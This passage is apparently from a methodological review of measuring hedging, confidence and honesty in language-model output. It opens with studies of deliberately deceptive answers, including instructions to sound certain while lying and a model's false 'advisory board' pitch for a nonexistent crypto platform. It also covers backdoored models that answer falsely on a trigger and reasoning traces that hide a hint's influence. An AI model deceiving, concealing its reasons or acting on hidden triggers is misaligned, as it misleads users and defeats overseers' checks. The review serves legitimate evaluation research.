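Qwen defended its deceptive answers less readily, but the gap in belief was much larger. Low belief identified deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for low commitment. On DeceptionBench the figures were 0.88 and 0.73.

The researchers asked people how confident the answers sounded, but didn't count hedges or boosters. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers that people considered deceptive averaged 7.44 and the others averaged 7.85. The difference is small, which suggests that even a perfect measure of expressed confidence would be of little use for finding deceptive answers. These people also saw the model's reasoning, which may have affected their ratings.

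Instructions can also remove any hedges that might have revealed a deceptive answer. One prompt asked for a false answer that appeared honest, and another added an instruction to sound as certain as possible and avoid hedging. Among Qwen's deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime, the added instruction raised average commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed below 0.1.

Even without such an instruction, a deceptive answer may contain no words that a list would match. In one scenario, Qwen was asked to promote a nonexistent cryptocurrency platform and suggested describing it as "backed by a prestigious advisory board" of former executives from large companies. Its answer contains none of the hedges or boosters used to score the car example. Qwen gave the answer the highest rating for commitment and the lowest for belief.

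The results for belief have several limitations. The monitor agreed well with human labels (F-measure of 0.92 for deceptive answers) but less well with other LLM judges (kappa of 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash). It was also instructed to look in the reasoning for signs that the model recognised a falsehood. A model that has just written "this is false" is likely to report low belief, so the two measures partly overlap. Some answers were sales tactics or ethical choices, for which "factually correct" has no clear meaning.

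Belief ratings can also fail completely. The researchers tested models trained to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared in the prompt. One of these models, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, gave its false answers an average belief of 0.87, and its ratings separated false answers from true ones no better than chance. The model may have come to treat the false answers as true, in which case they would be errors rather than lies.

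### Hesitancy as a style

*Saying More Than They Know* looks at the opposite case, in which a text sounds doubtful without saying what the doubt is about. It compares 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It divides markers of uncertainty into two groups:

| Group | What it includes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
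| "Genuine" | Modal verbs, adverbs, conditions and sources | "may", "probably", "judging by the biopsy results" |
| "Performed" | Claims of complexity, and references to unnamed conditions or perspectives | "deeply nuanced", "from a certain perspective" |

In their essays, the models used performed markers about twice as often as people did, averaging one every nine sentences. They used genuine markers at a rate of 0.242 per sentence, between the experts (0.283) and the non-experts (0.182). Most ordinary lists of hedges contain genuine markers, such as "may" and "probably", so they would probably miss the models' heavier use of performed markers.

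The labels "genuine" and "performed" describe only the wording, because the study didn't measure what the writers believed. "Probably" would still count as a genuine marker if a model added it to a claim it would repeat every time. A writer who says "It depends on how one defines causation", one of the paper's examples of performed hesitancy, might be making a serious point. "Specific" and "vague" would be more accurate labels.

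A language model identified the markers one sentence at a time, using definitions and examples of each type. The paper reports no formal comparison of its labels with human coders' labels, so we don't know how many are correct. The labelling model might, for instance, recognise stock phrases from other models more reliably than similar remarks by people, which would exaggerate the difference.

Another difference is that the prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human essays were existing publications written without such instructions. The paper suggests that this request probably reduced performed hesitancy. But the request could instead have increased it, since a vague remark about complexity is an easy way to comply. Comparing essays written with and without the request would show which happened.

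### Word counts and human lies

Psychologists tried to detect lies by counting words long before chatbots existed. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) reports five experiments in which students lied or told the truth. In three, students argued for and against their real opinion on abortion. In another, they described people they liked as if they disliked them, and people they disliked as if they liked them. In the last, some students took a dollar from a book and others did not, and all of them denied taking it.

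The researchers used LIWC to measure 29 features, mostly categories of words, in the 568 resulting texts. Five categories were useful in more than one experiment. The table shows the difference between honest and dishonest texts as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the category was more common in honest texts.

| Category | Average d | Range over the five experiments |
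|---|---|---|
| Exclusive words ("but", "without") | 0.54 | 0.02 to 1.23 |
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 0.36 | −0.24 to 0.85 |
| Third-person pronouns ("she", "they") | 0.16 | −0.21 to 0.30 |
| Negative emotion ("hate", "worthless") | −0.15 | −0.42 to 0.40 |
| Motion verbs ("walk", "go") | −0.20 | −0.40 to 0.09 |

Newman and colleagues had expected most of these differences. They suggest that liars say "I" less often to distance themselves from their statements, and that inventing a story leaves less mental capacity for distinctions such as "I took the bus but not the train". However, for four of the five categories, the difference between liars and truth-tellers reversed in at least one experiment.

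LIWC's categories for tentativeness and certainty were among the 29 features, but neither entered any of the equations for predicting lies. Liars and truth-tellers may still have hedged at different rates, but measuring hedging added too little to predictions based on the other words.

The researchers checked whether the cues transferred by fitting an equation to four experiments and testing it on the fifth. Random guessing would be right half the time.

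| Experiment used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Abortion, on video | 59% |
| Abortion, typed | 59% |
| Abortion, handwritten | 67% |
| Feelings about friends | 53% |
| Stolen dollar | 48% |

Of the three topics, the equations did better than chance only on abortion, which was also the topic of two of the four experiments used to train them.

The paper's best-known figures are higher, at 61% for all five experiments and 67% for the three on abortion. Human judges who read the abortion texts were right 52% of the time. But the 61% and 67% come from an equation fitted to the same texts it was tested on. The accuracies in the table, weighted by the number of texts, average about 58% for all five experiments and 61% for abortion, which is still above the judges' 52% but by a smaller margin.

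An accuracy of 61% would be of little use where lies are rare. The equation correctly identified 59% of the lies and 62% of the honest texts. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, it would flag 59 lies and 342 honest statements, so only about 15% of the flagged statements would be lies.

Later research found more cues, but none were strong. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch et al., 2015) combined results for 79 cues from 44 studies that used software. Liars expressed more negative emotion and referred less often to thinking, but they didn't express more uncertainty than truth-tellers. The overall effect was small and depended on conditions such as the type of event and how motivated the liars were. A shorter meta-analysis, Hauch et al. (2012), also found small effects, in the same direction as Newman and colleagues had found for all five of their categories.

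A cue that suggests lying in one setting can suggest honesty in another. Newman and colleagues found that liars used fewer third-person pronouns, and in one of their equations, words for the senses were a sign of honesty. *On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 text-based conversations, found that people used more pronouns referring to others, and more words for seeing and touching, when they lied.

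These cues may transfer even less well from people to language models. In people, they are thought to come from guilt, personal distance and the effort of inventing a story, but a model's use of "I" probably depends more on its training.

### Admissions of ignorance

Finding statements such as "I don't know" is a narrower task that suits a list better. The program only has to decide whether a reply admits ignorance, and many replies do so with the same few phrases. A list can still make mistakes, as it would if its entries were "I don't know" and "I'm not sure":

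| Reply | Match | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know when that song came out." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't find any information on a song called Qiameth 45." | No | Yes |
| "The concept of time and its beginning are not yet determined." | No | Yes, on behalf of everyone |
| "I don't know why people say 2023. It came out in 2021." | Yes | No |
| "I'm not sure you'll like it, but it came out in 2021." | Yes | No |

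*BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the replies about Qiameth 45 and the beginning of time as examples of honest answers. The other replies are invented. Adding "I can't" to the list would catch the reply about Qiameth 45, but it would also match "I can't help with that", which may be a refusal to share something the model knows. Researchers could avoid some false matches by searching only for longer phrases or checking whether the reply also gives an answer.

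Chern and colleagues asked nine models questions that they considered impossible to answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. They measured how often each model declined to answer without being told that it could. The models rarely declined, although all nine are now out of date. A high refusal rate wouldn't be enough to show honesty, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score.

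For this reason, the researchers also used questions that do have answers and estimated which of them each model knew. They sampled several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counted the question as known if the model could answer it correctly in this way. They then scored the model's normal answers with two measures:

answer rate = correct answers / known questions

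self-knowledge rate = (correct answers to known questions + admissions on unknown questions) / all questions

Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. It answers 60 of these correctly and outputs "I don't know" for the other 10. For the 30 questions it can't answer, it outputs "I don't know" 12 times and a wrong answer 18 times. Its answer rate is 60/70, or 86%, and its self-knowledge rate is (60 + 12)/100, or 72%. A perfect phrase list would find all 22 "I don't know" responses, but 10 of them are false because the model could have answered those questions.

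False admissions aren't necessarily dishonest. The model may have underestimated itself, or its training may have made it overly cautious about a subject. The self-knowledge rate also mixes honesty with accuracy. If a model believes that a song came out in 2021 but the correct year is 2023, the question counts as unknown, so the model gets credit for saying "I don't know" but not for saying what it believes.

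Researchers could adapt the method from MASK to test whether a model is feigning ignorance. They would ask the same questions with and without a reason to hide the answer, such as a sales target for the car dealer's chatbot. If the chatbot reported the accident without the target but said "I don't know" with it, that would be evidence of dishonesty. A phrase list could find the claims of ignorance in both sets of replies, but researchers would need to compare the two sets to get that evidence.

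## Do trained classifiers and LLM judges measure better?

Trained classifiers usually match human labels better than simpler methods, as long as the text resembles their training data. LLM judges can take context into account, but their results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Without hand-labelled texts, a disagreement between a word list and an LLM judge, like the one Chen found in interviews, doesn't show which is wrong.

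### The 2010 hedge-detection competition

Much of the research on trained hedge detectors goes back to a competition at the 2010 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). Choi and colleagues' training texts came from this competition, in which teams trained programs on some of the labelled sentences from biology papers and Wikipedia articles and tested them on others.

One task was to decide whether a sentence contained uncertain information. Another, which used only the biology papers, was to find each hedge and its scope. In a sentence such as "The protein may bind to DNA and occurs in the liver", a program would have to mark "may bind to DNA" and leave out the part about the liver. A plain word list can't do this.

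The best F-measure was 86.4 for finding hedged sentences in biology papers, but only 57.3 for working out which words a hedge applied to. For finding hedged sentences in Wikipedia, it was 60.2.

These results are old, but the gap between the two kinds of text persisted. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap two years later. In 2017, Heike Adel and Hinrich Schütze's neural networks set a new record on the Wikipedia sentences but only roughly matched the best earlier program on the biology ones. Biologists hedge with a fairly small set of words, such as "may" and "suggest", so a more powerful model probably has little to add.

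### Hedges in spoken stories

*Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on transcripts of speech. In them, 21 people who had watched a Road Runner cartoon each told its story three times. One researcher marked every hedge, including "like", "kind of", "or something" and improvised adjectives such as "circley". A second person labelled a tenth of the transcripts and agreed almost perfectly with the first (kappa = 0.985).

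The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four-fifths of the 5,508 lines and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every line had been in the test set. They compared BERT with two larger models, which they gave instructions and, in some tests, three worked examples.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the labelled lines | 88.3% | 93.4% | 90.8 |
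| GPT-4o, with three examples | 61.3% | 84.8% | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, with three examples | 51.8% | 79.9% | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, without the three examples | 43.0% | 71.1% | 53.6 |

BERT identified hedges far better than the larger models, partly because it was trained on thousands of the researcher's labels. The labels followed a detailed scheme in which "just" is a hedge unless it means "only", and "um" is never a hedge. A person who had read only three examples would probably make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

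BERT might also score lower on a new speaker or a new story. Everyone described the same cartoon three times, and Paige and colleagues don't say whether they kept each person's retellings together when they split the lines into training and test sets. If they didn't, BERT could have been tested on lines nearly identical to ones it was trained on. The study also reports no results for a word list, so it doesn't show how much training improved on one. A detector trained to find "circley" and "you know" may be of little use for a chatbot's medical advice.

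### A rater for assertiveness

A hedge detector finds words, but researchers often want to know how sure a whole text sounds. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict this directly. They had 14 people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit debates and explanations by a language model. The raters agreed moderately well, with a typical rater's scores having a correlation of about 0.7 with the average.

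The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these ratings and compared it with earlier methods, including a program that relied on individual epistemic words. On texts from the same five sources, the fine-tuned model's mean squared error was less than half that of the earlier methods.

A harder test was to train on four of the sources and predict ratings for the fifth. These are the average errors over the five possible choices, including results for a Llama model that the researchers added in March 2025:

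| Rater | Average error on the source left out |
|---|---|
| Earlier trained rater (SciBERT) | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.87 |

The errors are standardised, but the paper doesn't give the formula. If the researchers divided by the variance of the human ratings, a program that gave every text the average rating would have an error of 1. In that case, the fine-tuned GPT-4o was no better than such a program on an unfamiliar kind of text, and the Llama model was only slightly better.

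The SciBERT rater was also much more accurate on text similar to its training data. Its error was 0.83 on scientific texts from the collection its developers had trained it on, and between 1.56 and 2.31 on the other four sources.

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 467 Americans to rate explanations that GPT-4 had written about political claims, along with less assertive and more assertive versions rewritten by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings overall, but only 0.40 among the original explanations, 0.37 among the more assertive versions and 0.05 among the less assertive ones. The scores distinguished the less assertive versions from the more assertive ones, but were much worse at ranking texts within each group.

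The researchers conclude from the survey that assertiveness has almost no relationship with the model's internal confidence, because the correlation was only 0.05. But a low correlation was largely inevitable, since they had reworded two-thirds of the explanations without changing the model's confidence. In a separate analysis of GPT-4's explanations, the correlation was 0.3, which is still weak and is better evidence of a mismatch than the survey result.

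### LLM ratings and word vectors in parliament

For the Evidence-Minus-Intuition score (EMI), which the original study calculated from word vectors, there is a direct comparison on the same labelled texts. Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, scored 15 million passages from parliaments in seven countries. Their new version averages two scores:

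1. Three small language models rate each passage from 0 to 4 for evidence-based language and again for "evidence-free" language, and a program subtracts one rating from the other.
2. A newer embedding model, which turns a whole passage into a single vector, compares the passage with 15 terms for evidence and 15 for intuition, each followed by a definition.

The AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.825 on the 592 passages from the US Congress that people had rated for the original study, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell by about a sixth.

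The gain is statistically significant (Z = 2.59), but its size is uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.06. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the LLM ratings, because the researchers also changed the embedding model and the list of terms, and reported no AUC for the ratings alone.

A small gain could still be worthwhile for 15 million passages, particularly since the new method works in several languages. However, all 592 test passages are in English, so the AUC can't show whether a score means the same in other languages. The researchers translated the terms and checked the translations, but they don't report comparing the scores with human ratings in German, Italian, Icelandic, Polish or Turkish.

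The new version still lists accusatory words, such as "dishonest" and "deception", among its terms for intuition. One of the study's examples of a negative score is a speech in which a Turkish speaker reminds parliament that a colleague called a minister a liar on 23 September 1993. The speaker is angry, but he also cites the earlier speech by its exact date.

### Three measurements of the same reasoning traces

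*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how far automatic methods can diverge when there are no human labels. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

He measured this in three ways:

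- **Patterns:** a program searched each trace for phrases such as "professor suggests" or "grading key says".
- **Patterns plus judges:** if no pattern matched, three LLM judges read the trace and the majority decided.
- **Separate judge:** Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from Anthropic, read every trace without using the patterns.

The table gives the share of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the hint. Kappa measures agreement between the patterns plus judges and the separate judge.

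| Hint in the prompt | Patterns | Patterns plus judges | Separate judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes it's B | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency: you chose B in an earlier conversation | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata: tags in the question give B as the answer | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader: the grading system expects B | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
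| Unethical: unauthorised access to the answer key revealed B | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

The paper gives an overall figure of 74.4% for the patterns, but the five rates listed above it in the same column average 81.9% when weighted by the number of cases. The paper's rates for the twelve models do average 74.4%, so its two sets of figures contradict each other. Depending on which set is correct, the three judges added either 8 percentage points to the patterns or less than 1.

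The sycophancy hints produced the widest disagreement:

| | Separate judge: yes | Separate judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns plus judges: yes | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Patterns plus judges: no | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The two methods agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. The patterns plus judges say yes to 97.2% of traces and the separate judge to 53.9%, so chance alone would produce an agreement of

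(0.972 × 0.539) + (0.028 × 0.461) ≈ 0.537

Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

This is close to zero, but the disagreement runs almost entirely in one direction. In 883 cases only the patterns plus judges gave a yes, and in 2 cases only the separate judge did. If both methods made random errors at similar rates, the disagreements would go in both directions.

Similar totals can also hide disagreement on individual traces. For the grader hints, the two methods differ by only 2.9 percentage points overall, but they classify 543 of the 2,829 traces differently. Most of these differences cancel out in the totals, because 313 go one way and 230 the other.

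### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The disagreement is one-sided mainly because the patterns detect whether a trace mentions the hint, while the separate judge assesses whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

In one typical trace, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. A pattern matches "professor suggested", so the trace counts as acknowledging the hint. The separate judge marks the trace negative because the model presents B as a conclusion it reached independently. Both verdicts are correct by their own standards, so the low agreement between the methods (a kappa of 0.06) doesn't show that either works badly.

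Which standard is better depends on the purpose. The mention in this trace is useful to somebody monitoring a model for outside influence, because it shows that a professor's opinion was in the prompt. But it isn't enough for somebody who wants a truthful account of the model's reasons. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have worked out B independently is probably false.

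A yes-or-no verdict loses this distinction. The separate judge answers "no" both for a trace that names the professor but claims independence and for one that never mentions the professor.

The companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), prints the judges' instructions, which explain much of the result. They tell a judge to say no if the model mentions the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently. The panel of three judges received the same instructions as the separate judge. The combined method therefore counts any mention of the hint if a pattern matches, but only reliance on the hint if none does, and adds the two counts together.

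The judges were also given different amounts of text. Each panel member got up to 4,000 characters of a trace, and the separate judge up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. The typical OLMo-3-7B trace had 3,818 tokens, or very roughly 15,000 characters, so the panel would have been given only about a quarter of it.

LLM judges can also find a hint where there may be none. The separate judge returned yes for a trace that called an answer "most consistent with the expected format". It apparently treated "expected format" as a reference to the tags that contained the answer. The judge's instructions stated that there was a hint and that the model had followed it, which may have encouraged this reading. No human labelled the traces, so we can't tell how common such errors are.

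### Why tests without hints can't reveal echoes

Young tested the patterns on traces from prompts without hints to reduce false matches. This is a sensible way to find patterns that match ordinary reasoning, as "string match" might if it often occurred in answers to programming questions.

But testing on prompts without hints can't reveal matches that only echo the hint. Many models begin a trace by restating the prompt, and several patterns use the hint's own words, such as "Stanford professor", "previous conversation" and "answer key database". A pattern could therefore have no false matches in the test and still match every restatement of a hint in the real data.

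To measure echoes, researchers need traces from prompts that contain the hint. It would be useful to compare traces in which the model followed the hint with those in which it kept its original answer. If "Stanford professor" were equally common in both, the phrase would be a poor indicator of whether the model had followed the hint.

The same problem affects another result in the companion paper. Keywords such as "professor" and "grader" occurred in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognised the hint's influence and suppressed it in their answers. Some of the gap may simply be because a model often restates the prompt while reasoning and has no need to do so in a short answer.

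### How the choice of method changes a ranking

Young's methods also rank the models differently by how open they are about hints. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve models with the patterns plus judges, at 98.9%, but seventh with the separate judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). The companion paper describes the rankings as stable, although its own table contradicts this.

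Even with a single judge, the ranking of models depends on how researchers combine results across types of hint. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 24.2% for the professor hints and 96.4% for the grader hints. Young's overall rates give more weight to hints that a model followed more often. Weighting each type of hint equally moves Qwen from seventh to third and GPT-OSS-120B from second to fifth.

Results from different studies are even harder to compare. An earlier study reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young found 94.8% with patterns plus judges and 74.8% with the separate judge. The scoring method isn't the only possible reason for the gap, because Young's hints were also more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies.

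### Judges that mark down hedged answers

Researchers who study hedging often use an LLM judge to decide whether an answer is correct. If hedges influence the judge's decision, they can create a false link between hedging and error.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a test called EMBER to look for this bias. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and wrote versions with a hedge, with a booster and with neither. Five judges then compared each version with a reference answer. This is how often the judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

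| Judge | No marker | Booster | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge. People didn't show this bias in a smaller test with 100 answers of each type, where their accuracy was 87.3% without a marker and 87.0% with a hedge. That sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's is very unlikely.

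Some of the hedges were strange in context. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names the character. A judge might reasonably treat that opening as a refusal, so the results may exaggerate the penalty for milder hedges such as "I think".

The effect on a study of hedging could be large. Suppose that 80% of answers are right whether or not they contain a hedge, so hedging reveals nothing about errors. GPT-4o's rates from EMBER would then produce these results:

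| | Answers without a marker | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Right but marked wrong | 5.8% | 21.0% |
| Wrong and marked wrong | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| Total marked wrong | 22% | 39% |

A researcher who trusted the judge would conclude that hedged answers were much riskier, although the entire difference came from the judge.

Newer models have replaced all five judges tested in EMBER, so its results for particular models are out of date. A more recent study, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), also suggests that much of the bias can come from how researchers write the test answers. It tested GPT-4o-mini on short answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot with 80 answers, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones.

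The researchers read the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and repeated the test with 5,120 answers. The judge then accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. The 60% was also a very rough figure because the pilot had only 20 answers of each kind.

The judge still preferred assertive wording when it compared two answers. When both were correct, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties, even though the two answers stated the same fact. When only the hedged answer was correct, the judge chose it in 1,277 of 1,280 cases, so the preference almost never overrode a difference in accuracy.

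These results don't refute EMBER. The hedges were milder, the questions were easy enough for the judge to score almost perfectly, and Datta and Baitalik tested only one judge, an older model. The assertive answers may also have looked more like the short reference answers. Still, the study is a good reason to have the judge mark each answer separately when measuring correctness.

### Seven models, one text

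A judge's scores can also be consistent with each other but differ from other judges' scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 conference calls in which managers answered analysts' questions. The 13 measures included sentiment, uncertainty and how specific the answers were. Every model received the same transcripts, definitions and scales.

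The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. Agreement was high for sentiment, at 0.85, but only 0.32 for integrity. These were inexpensive models available in November 2025. Newer, more powerful models agreed more closely but still differed substantially.

The results for uncertainty are the most relevant to hedging. The models ranked the calls fairly consistently by uncertainty but gave them different scores. Averaging all seven models gives a reliability of 0.90 for rankings and 0.65 for the scores themselves, where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the variation in single scores came from differences between the calls, while nearly two-thirds came from some models generally scoring higher than others.

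An uncertainty score of 0.6 therefore means little unless we know which model produced it. Comparing two groups of texts is safer if the same model scores both, but researchers who switch models halfway through a study could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the texts.

Two models can cite the same passage and still disagree on the score. In one call, the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effects of tariffs. OpenAI's model cited this and gave a political-risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0, because it didn't classify them as a political risk.

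The models' own confidence ratings didn't help identify unreliable scores. About 30% of all scores had a confidence rating of exactly 0.80. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, their average correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than the usual 0.52.

The models disagreed even when their instructions were precise. For one measure, each model had to count specific terms, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. This measure had the lowest agreement of all, with an average correlation of 0.23. The typical count ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another. Some models also estimated the text's word count at about a tenth of the true number, while another estimated more than double.

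Using the true number of words raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. So a researcher who wants an LLM to measure hedges per 100 words should have it label the hedges and let an ordinary program do the counting.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also compared the models with established word lists. The models agreed best on sentiment, but even there their average score had a correlation of only 0.29 with the word list's score. Share prices reacted worse to calls with more uncertainty when it was measured with any of the models, but there was no significant relationship when it was measured with the word list.

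This doesn't prove that the models measured uncertainty better. They may have responded to bad news in general, which would also affect share prices. The researchers had no human ratings of the calls, and they treat the lists and the models as alternative ways of defining a measure.

### Cost, repeatability, transparency and instructions

Cost matters less than it used to. Young paid $48.99 for the separate judge, or about half a cent per trace. Judging a million similar traces would cost about $4,800, while searching them for patterns would cost almost nothing. For a trained classifier, the main cost is usually labelling the examples.

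A trained classifier is as repeatable as a word list if researchers save the finished model and its settings. Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia chose LLM judges that anyone can download, partly to make their ratings repeatable. Young describes his panel of judges as running locally, but the settings in the companion paper include model versions labelled "cloud", so other researchers may not be able to repeat that part of the study exactly.

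Anyone who reads Young's patterns can predict that "Stanford professor" will match text that repeats the hint. A trained classifier is harder to inspect because it may have thousands or millions of internal values that don't usefully explain its decisions. An LLM judge can write a justification, but that doesn't prove how it reached its score. In the study of conference calls, the models' sentiment scores were closely related, but their justifications were only moderately similar.

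LLM judges are the most flexible, since a researcher can change what they measure by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. This helps when the definition of a hedge needs to fit a new kind of text, but small choices in the prompt can also change the results by accident. Given three examples each time, GPT-4o had an F-measure of 71.2 when Paige and colleagues asked it to list the hedges in a line, and 61.6 when they asked it to label every word.

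## How can a word-list result be checked and corrected?

Researchers can check a word list by having people label a random sample of the texts it scored. This matters most in comparisons, because a list that misses more of one model's hedges than another's can make the models appear to differ when they don't. Several statistical methods use the human labels to correct the result.

### A validation procedure

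Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, warn that automated methods are no substitute for careful thought and need validation for each new problem. For a list of hedges, the validation could have six steps:

1. Decide exactly what the list should measure, such as the share of answers that express doubt about their main claim.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from each model and condition, including answers without a match.
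3. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the list's matches.
4. Calculate precision and recall separately for each model and condition.
5. Remove a few random items from the list and repeat the analysis, many times over.
6. Publish the list, the matching rules and the error rates.

The labels must use the same unit as the result. If a list finds half of all hedged sentences and its misses are independent, it will flag about 94% of the answers that contain four hedged sentences, because it has to find only one of the four. So recall measured on sentences can't be used to correct the share of answers that contain hedging. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge that looks for faults in conversations with AI agents, describes its own correction as a rough illustration because it mixed units in this way.

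People who see a program's verdict tend to agree with it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge program checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, and people labelled a sample to test the judge. The labelling form showed them the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulled the labels towards it, so the judge's measured accuracy is probably too high.

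Lasser and colleagues removed random words from their lists to test their result about politicians' links. For a simple count, removing the most frequent items, such as "about", one at a time also helps. A result that stays stable under these tests can still be wrong. For example, a program that ignores negation will ignore it with every shortened list.

For the last step, the published lists and rules of *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* are a good model.

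### A false difference between two models

Suppose that models A and B both hedge in 30% of their answers. A list finds 80% of A's hedged answers, because A mostly writes "perhaps" and "might". It finds only 50% of B's, because B prefers phrases like "I can't confirm this". It also wrongly flags 5% of the unhedged answers from each model. These are the results for 1,000 answers from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
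|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 300 | 300 |
| Hedged answers that the list flags | 240 | 150 |
| Unhedged answers that the list flags | 35 | 35 |
| All flagged answers | 275 (27.5%) | 185 (18.5%) |

Model A appears to hedge 9 percentage points more often, although the two models hedge equally often. Collecting more answers, even a million from each model, would leave the false gap at 9 points and make it look more certain.

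Reading only the flagged answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the list's precision is similar for A (87%) and B (81%). The large difference is in the hedged answers it misses, so the sample has to include answers without a match.

Errors distort the comparison less if they are equally common for both models. If the list also found only half of A's hedged answers, both observed rates would be 18.5%. Both would be too low, but they would correctly show that the models hedge equally often. Equal error rates make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create or reverse one as long as the list does better than chance.

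### Correcting the rates

The correction uses recall and specificity, which is the share of unhedged answers that the list correctly leaves unflagged (95% in the example). The observed rate is made up of correct and false flags:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

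Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. For model A, it gives (0.275 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.75 = 30%. The table shows what happens if researchers instead pool the two samples and use the average recall of 65% for both models:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
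|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9 points |
| Separate recalls (80% and 50%) | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Pooled recall (65%) | 37.5% | 22.5% | 15 points |

The pooled correction widens the false gap because it raises A's rate too much and B's too little.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two LLM judges marked answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. On biology, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead from one of the judges, Mistral Large:

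| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

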